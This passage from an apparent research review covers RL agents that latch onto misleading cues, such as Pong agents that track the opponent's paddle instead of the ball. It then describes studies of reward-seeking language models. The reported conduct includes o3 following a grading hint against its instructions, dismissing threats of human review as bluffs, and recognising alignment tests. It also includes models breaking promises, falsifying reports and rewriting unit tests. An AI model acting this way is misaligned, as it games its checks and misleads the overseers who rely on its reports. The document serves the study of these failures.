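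The agents do not learn the values of all features at the same rate. Brown and Young fitted 57 settings to the choices of all 298 agents, and these settings explain the difference between crosses and diamonds. If all values started at zero, training on a red cross would raise the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red, whereas training on a red diamond would raise the value of red about a quarter more than the value of diamonds.

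Brown and Young scored fit by the mismatch between predicted and observed choice rates, where 0 is perfect. They compared the full model with simpler versions. They also fitted the settings using only one-stage agents, then used those settings to predict the choices of two-stage agents.

| Model | Mismatch, all agents | Mismatch, two-stage agents predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
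| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting a separate score for every object and agent directly to that agent's choices still left a mismatch of 0.092. The full model came fairly close to that figure using only the training history. It predicted the favoured object in 88% of clear-cut pairs, or 79% when the researchers ignored episodes that ended without either object.

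The table also shows that an agent's early training matters, since the version that uses only the last stage does much worse. The evidence that the order matters is weaker, because ignoring the order hardly changes the overall fit. Order effects are therefore probably limited to goals that share a feature, where Brown and Young observed them directly.

This answers Shah's doubt well, at least in small mazes, because the preferences followed a pattern that researchers could predict without testing each agent. But the study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one seed per agent. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories partly substitute for repeated seeds. That is reasonable for averages across dozens of agents, but less reassuring for single cases such as the red diamond, because changing the seed alone made a large difference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's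 experiments.

### Watching the opponent instead of the ball

Unlike in the colour and shape experiments, nobody designed the overlap in Pong, where the misleading cue is another player's movement. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered it while building agents whose decisions people can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

In the Atari version of the game, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Their heights have a correlation above 99%, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching either one. The ball flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

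One of the researchers' agents chose its moves with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the objects on the screen. The tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the scores of both this agent and ordinary deep networks fell to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect a network's output, had not revealed this problem because they marked the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly.

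Hiding the opponent's paddle does not by itself show that an agent relied on it, because a missing paddle might confuse a network that never did. A second test keeps the opponent visible but holds it still while the ball travels towards the agent. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a wider range of agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points.

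| Player | Normal opponent | Opponent holds still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, given a list of objects and positions | 19 | −20 |
| PPO, given objects as spatial planes | 19 | 17 |
| Human beginners | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

The first four names are training methods, and the IMPALA agent also has a more complex network. The game should be easier when the opponent holds still, and the human players did slightly better. Most of the agents scored far worse, although the ball was still visible. Together with the decision tree, this is good evidence that these agents used the opponent to locate the ball. This wasn't true of every agent, since IMPALA kept most of its modest score and the agent with spatial planes lost almost none of its score.

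A still opponent gives the agent no useful information but doesn't mislead it, much like the random partner in GoalCycle3D. The equivalent of an anti-expert would be an opponent whose paddle moves away from the ball. If the agent's paddle moved the same way, the agent would almost certainly be tracking the opponent's paddle rather than the ball.

To fix this, the 2024 team removed the opponent from the decision-tree agent's input objects and retrained the agent. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. This works in Pong because the agent only needs information about the ball to return it. In GoalCycle3D, an agent without a partner would lose its easiest source of information about the order.

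The 2025 study covers 17 Atari games, most with changes that make them easier or keep them equally hard. Across 15 of these games, people mostly improved, but even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 when all the cars stopped.

However, a drop in score doesn't always mean that an agent has learned the wrong cue. In Boxing, the PPO agent fell from 99 points to −1 when its own fighter turned red, perhaps because it could no longer recognise itself, which would be a loss of capability. In Kangaroo, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the researchers removed the dangers. The 2024 paper points out that punching monkeys earns more than rescuing the baby kangaroo, so an agent that spends its time fighting is following its reward.

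### Seeds, balance and preference rates

A researcher running such a test should first decide how many seeds to use. If one seed in five produces a different preference, there is about a one-in-three chance that five trained agents will all show the same preference, and it takes 14 agents to bring that chance below 5%. Running more test episodes on a single agent doesn't lower it.

Every colour should also appear with every shape, in random positions, and the researcher should check the pictures at the resolution that the network receives. The vanishing lines in the yellow-line maze and the black objects among Brown and Young's black walls were hard for an agent to pick out, whatever its goal. Pure red, green and blue are safer than yellow, which an agent can detect through two channels.

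Results should give each agent's preference rate, along with how often it reached neither object. An average over agents can mislead, since 100 agents with no preference and two opposed groups of 50 both average 50%. The rates also need a baseline for accidents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference. If an agent heads for object $A$ in a share $q$ of episodes and for $B$ in the rest, with the same accident rate both ways, the observed rate for $A$ is

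$$0.8\,q+0.2\,(1-q)=0.2+0.6\,q$$

An observed rate of 65% then means that the agent was heading for $A$ in 75% of episodes.

Finding rare outcomes takes much more compute. If a kind of agent turns up once in 500 seeds, a researcher would have to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That takes about 1,000 GPU hours in the simplified maze, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for large models.

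## Applying the test to language models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models raise the same problem, with written answers in place of spheres. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader* scores its answers. The grader may be a program that tests the model's code or a second model that rates its writing. On most tasks, the answer the user asked for also gets the best score. On those tasks, a model that aims for what the user wants and one that aims for what the grader rewards give the same answers and get the same scores. A test that distinguishes them therefore needs tasks where the answer the user wants differs from the one the grader scores highest.

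### How the parts of the test carry over

| Part of the test | Sphere game | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Options with no visible difference in value | Spheres whose colours don't reveal the order | Answers that work equally well, such as two styles of the same code |
| Hidden rule | The rewarded order | What the grader rewards |
| Guide that agreed with the reward in training | An expert partner | The wishes of the user or developer |
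| Reversal | The partner walks a wrong order | The grader prefers one answer and the user the other |

In the sphere game the reward is right and the partner may be wrong, so the designer wants an agent that acts on the reward. But a language model's score is only a stand-in for what people want, so the designer wants a model that does what they want even when something else would score higher. The counterpart of the rule learner is therefore the model that developers worry about. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call such a model a *reward-seeker*, meaning one that represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does.

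Reward-seeking differs from *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could fake its test results but doesn't, because a grader would probably catch it. That model seeks reward without hacking it, and its behaviour looks just as the designers intended.

For this test, the biggest difference between a sphere agent and a language model is that the language model can read about its reward. A sphere agent learns what is rewarded by watching its partner or entering spheres. A language model may find the grading script, see a note in its prompt, or have read about graders in training, so a researcher can change what it expects without changing any reward. The test therefore measures something different. A sphere agent can respond to each penalty as it receives it, whereas the experiments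 below measure how a model responds to a reward it only expects.

The company Prime Intellect has used a training set-up that is closer to the original hidden rule. The model works on a visible task, with requirements such as keeping every sentence between 8 and 15 words long. It also earns reward for using a hidden word, which nobody tells it about. If $V$ and $H$ are the visible and hidden scores and $h$ is the weight on the hidden one, the reward is

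$$r=(1-h)\,V+h\,H$$

Suppose $h$ is 0.2 and the word raises $H$ from 0 to 1. Using the word then increases the reward as long as it lowers $V$ by less than 0.25. The model has to find the word by chance, as a sphere agent without a partner does the order. But the model learns the word through changes to its weights over many training steps, whereas the sphere agent has to find a new order in each episode with its weights fixed.

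### A hint that contradicts the instruction

OpenAI noticed that its o3 model and newer ones reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning for capabilities went on. The increase appeared in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about the o3 run, describes a very small task for studying such reasoning.

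The prompt tells the model to output an even number, but a block of grading data hints that an odd number would earn reward. The *gaming rate* is the share of answers that follow the hint. The researchers compared OpenAI's released o3 with an early and a late version from the run, both from before any safety training. The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the gaming rate, but the late version consistently had the highest rate of the three.

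The researchers renamed the reward field to test whether the model would follow any conspicuous hint. The model followed the hint more and more during training when the field had a name such as "score" or "grade", but didn't follow it when the field was called "cost" or "loss". The model was therefore responding to the label's meaning, not just to the presence of a hint.

The researchers also made the hint harder to read or less attractive to follow.

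| Change to the prompt | Late version's response |
|---|---|
| Hint written in brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to read | Decoded the hint by reasoning alone and followed it |
| Statement that following the hint would be misaligned, with increasingly emphatic requests not to | Still followed it in some answers |
| Notice that a given percentage of answers would undergo a check against the user's instructions | Responded somewhat to the percentage, but still followed the hint when a check was almost certain |
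| Notice that a human would review the reasoning behind any violation | Still followed it in some answers |

When the prompt threatened human review, the model often concluded that the threat was a bluff. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a sentence in a prompt doesn't reliably give the model the belief the researcher intended. The model considered nearly every plausible reading of the prompt, sometimes including the possibility that the developers wanted it to exploit the hint. The gaming rate therefore measures the model's tendency to favor one reading over another.

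The number task also can't show why the model wants reward, because a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks it to serve other aims would both follow the hint. In the discussion under the post, one commenter argued that a model with long-term aims of its own would avoid such an obvious hack because it would expose the model, so this model probably cared about reward for its own sake. One of the researchers replied that developers seldom retrain a model heavily over behaviour like this, so a model with other aims would risk little.

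The released o3 had a lower gaming rate, probably because of its safety training. The same researcher doubts that this training eliminated the tendency. When o3 ignores the hint, it often reasons at length about being in an alignment test, so part of the improvement may come from recognising tests.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model can also invalidate the test by recognising it. Højmark and colleagues show one model that sided with the user over the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass the test. To avoid this, they trained the conflict into the model instead of stating it in the prompt.

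The method uses *synthetic documents*, which are invented memos, news articles, papers and style guides that all treat some false claim as true. Each claim had about 4,600 documents, or roughly ten million tokens (words and pieces of words). The claims concerned harmless choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. One claim might be that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, while users prefer explicit loops. The documents described only what people or graders prefer. They contained no examples of AI models acting on those preferences, so the model had no such behavior to imitate.

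A single claim about what the grader likes isn't enough to show what a model is seeking. If the model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. This problem appeared in early trials, when a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership was trained on documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

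Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a style and the user prefers its opposite, and in the other copy's documents they trade places. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses the style and $R_2$ how often the second does, the gap is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The logarithms keep the gap meaningful when a model already uses one style nearly all the time. The logic resembles that of the budgerigar test, in which two groups see demonstrations of opposite but equally good solutions.

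To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Whether or not they are right, a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more reliable than the size of any single gap.

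### Later versions side more with the grader

The main experiment used four versions of o3 from successive points in its capabilities training, before any safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law.

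Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps in the other three pairings changed comparatively little, though they should have grown too if later versions had just become more responsive to anything in their documents. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two.

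The choice of quotation marks matters little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. The model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

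| Version | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The effect was also small in the early version and large in the late version on a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

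The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing changed little. The large effect came from documents about a grader that rewards honesty. This is consistent with the model already expecting reward for finishing. The early version broke fewer promises after either set of documents, probably because both sets repeatedly mentioned honesty.

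The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to hack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied versions of two models that had learned to rewrite the unit tests meant to check their code. Before that training, gpt-oss-120b used comprehensions 33 percentage points more often when the grader was the party that preferred them. After the training, the difference rose to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 points to 15.

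The o3 result comes from a single training run and may not hold for others. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. Either that training didn't make Olmo a reward-seeker, or the documents failed to change its beliefs in a way that affected its code. Højmark and colleagues warn of this ambiguity because they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

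### Whether varied training helps

Reward-seeking may grow because it is useful almost everywhere. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

To see why this is plausible, suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes split evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment is practiced for 1,000 episodes if there are 10 environments, but for only 10 if there are 1,000. A strategy that carries over perfectly between environments is practiced for all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

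*Physics of RL* works through a toy model of this competition. The model sorts answers into those that begin with reasoning about the grader and those that rely on skills specific to the task. Let $p$ be the share of the first kind, and let $S_g$ and $S_l$ be the average rewards of the two kinds. Leaving out the links between environments, such a model has roughly the form

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=k\,p\,(1-p)\,(S_g-S_l)$$

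where $k$ sets the speed of learning. Reasoning about the grader spreads while it earns more than the alternative. Practice improves both skills, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. In the simulations, adding environments increased reward-seeking on two conditions: it had to give an advantage on average, and it had to carry over at least as well as task-specific skills. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed to win.

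Those conditions may not hold in real training. One commenter suggested that drives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to find and learn. Another pointed out that general skills needn't involve reward at all, since arithmetic is also useful in many environments. Measurements could help settle such arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training.

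The hypothesis is compatible with the advice to use more varied partners to stop agents from copying, though the two seem to conflict. Bad partners help because an agent loses points by copying them. Variety that doesn't penalize copying can have the opposite effect, as it did in GoalCycle3D, where a wider range of field sizes kept the agent following its expert.

A language model never loses reward by satisfying the grader, since the grader assigns the reward. Adding tasks can penalise a model for misjudging what its grader rewards, but not for trying to satisfy it. Højmark and colleagues likewise warn that a broader range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking.

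A developer could add tasks with false hints about the grader, so that following a hint loses reward. This would be the closest equivalent to training with anti-experts, and it might well lower the gaming rate in the number task. But the model could learn only that hints are unreliable and keep seeking reward in other ways. So the developer would have to repeat the contrastive test, which doesn't use hints in the prompt.

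### Testing whether a language model copies another agent

A researcher could also give language models the original test, with another agent as the partner and five labelled boxes with a hidden order in place of the spheres. At each turn, the model would read which box the other agent opened, choose a box and see its own points, but not the other agent's. The other agent would follow the rewarded order for two laps and then switch to the fully wrong order. A model that copied the other agent would lose a point at nearly every turn after the switch, while one that relied on its own rewards could return to the order that had worked before.

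Because the model can read, the test needs extra controls. The model might treat the other agent's choices as an implied instruction, so the prompt should state that the user wants as many points as possible. It might also follow any sequence in the prompt, whoever produced it. To check this, the researcher could present the same choices as the output of a random number generator. If the model follows them just as closely, it isn't responding to another agent in particular. The test would also need solo trials.

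Researchers could run the test without putting the conflict in the prompt by training models on synthetic documents. Højmark and colleagues kept other models' behaviour out of their documents to prevent imitation, but a study measuring imitation could include it. One copy of a model would train on documents in which other AI models write loops while the grader rewards comprehensions, and a second copy would train on documents with the two styles swapped. The difference between the copies' coding styles would show whether the model follows what other models do or what earns reward. Repeating this on early and late versions from one training run would show whether reinforcement learning shifts the model from one to the other.
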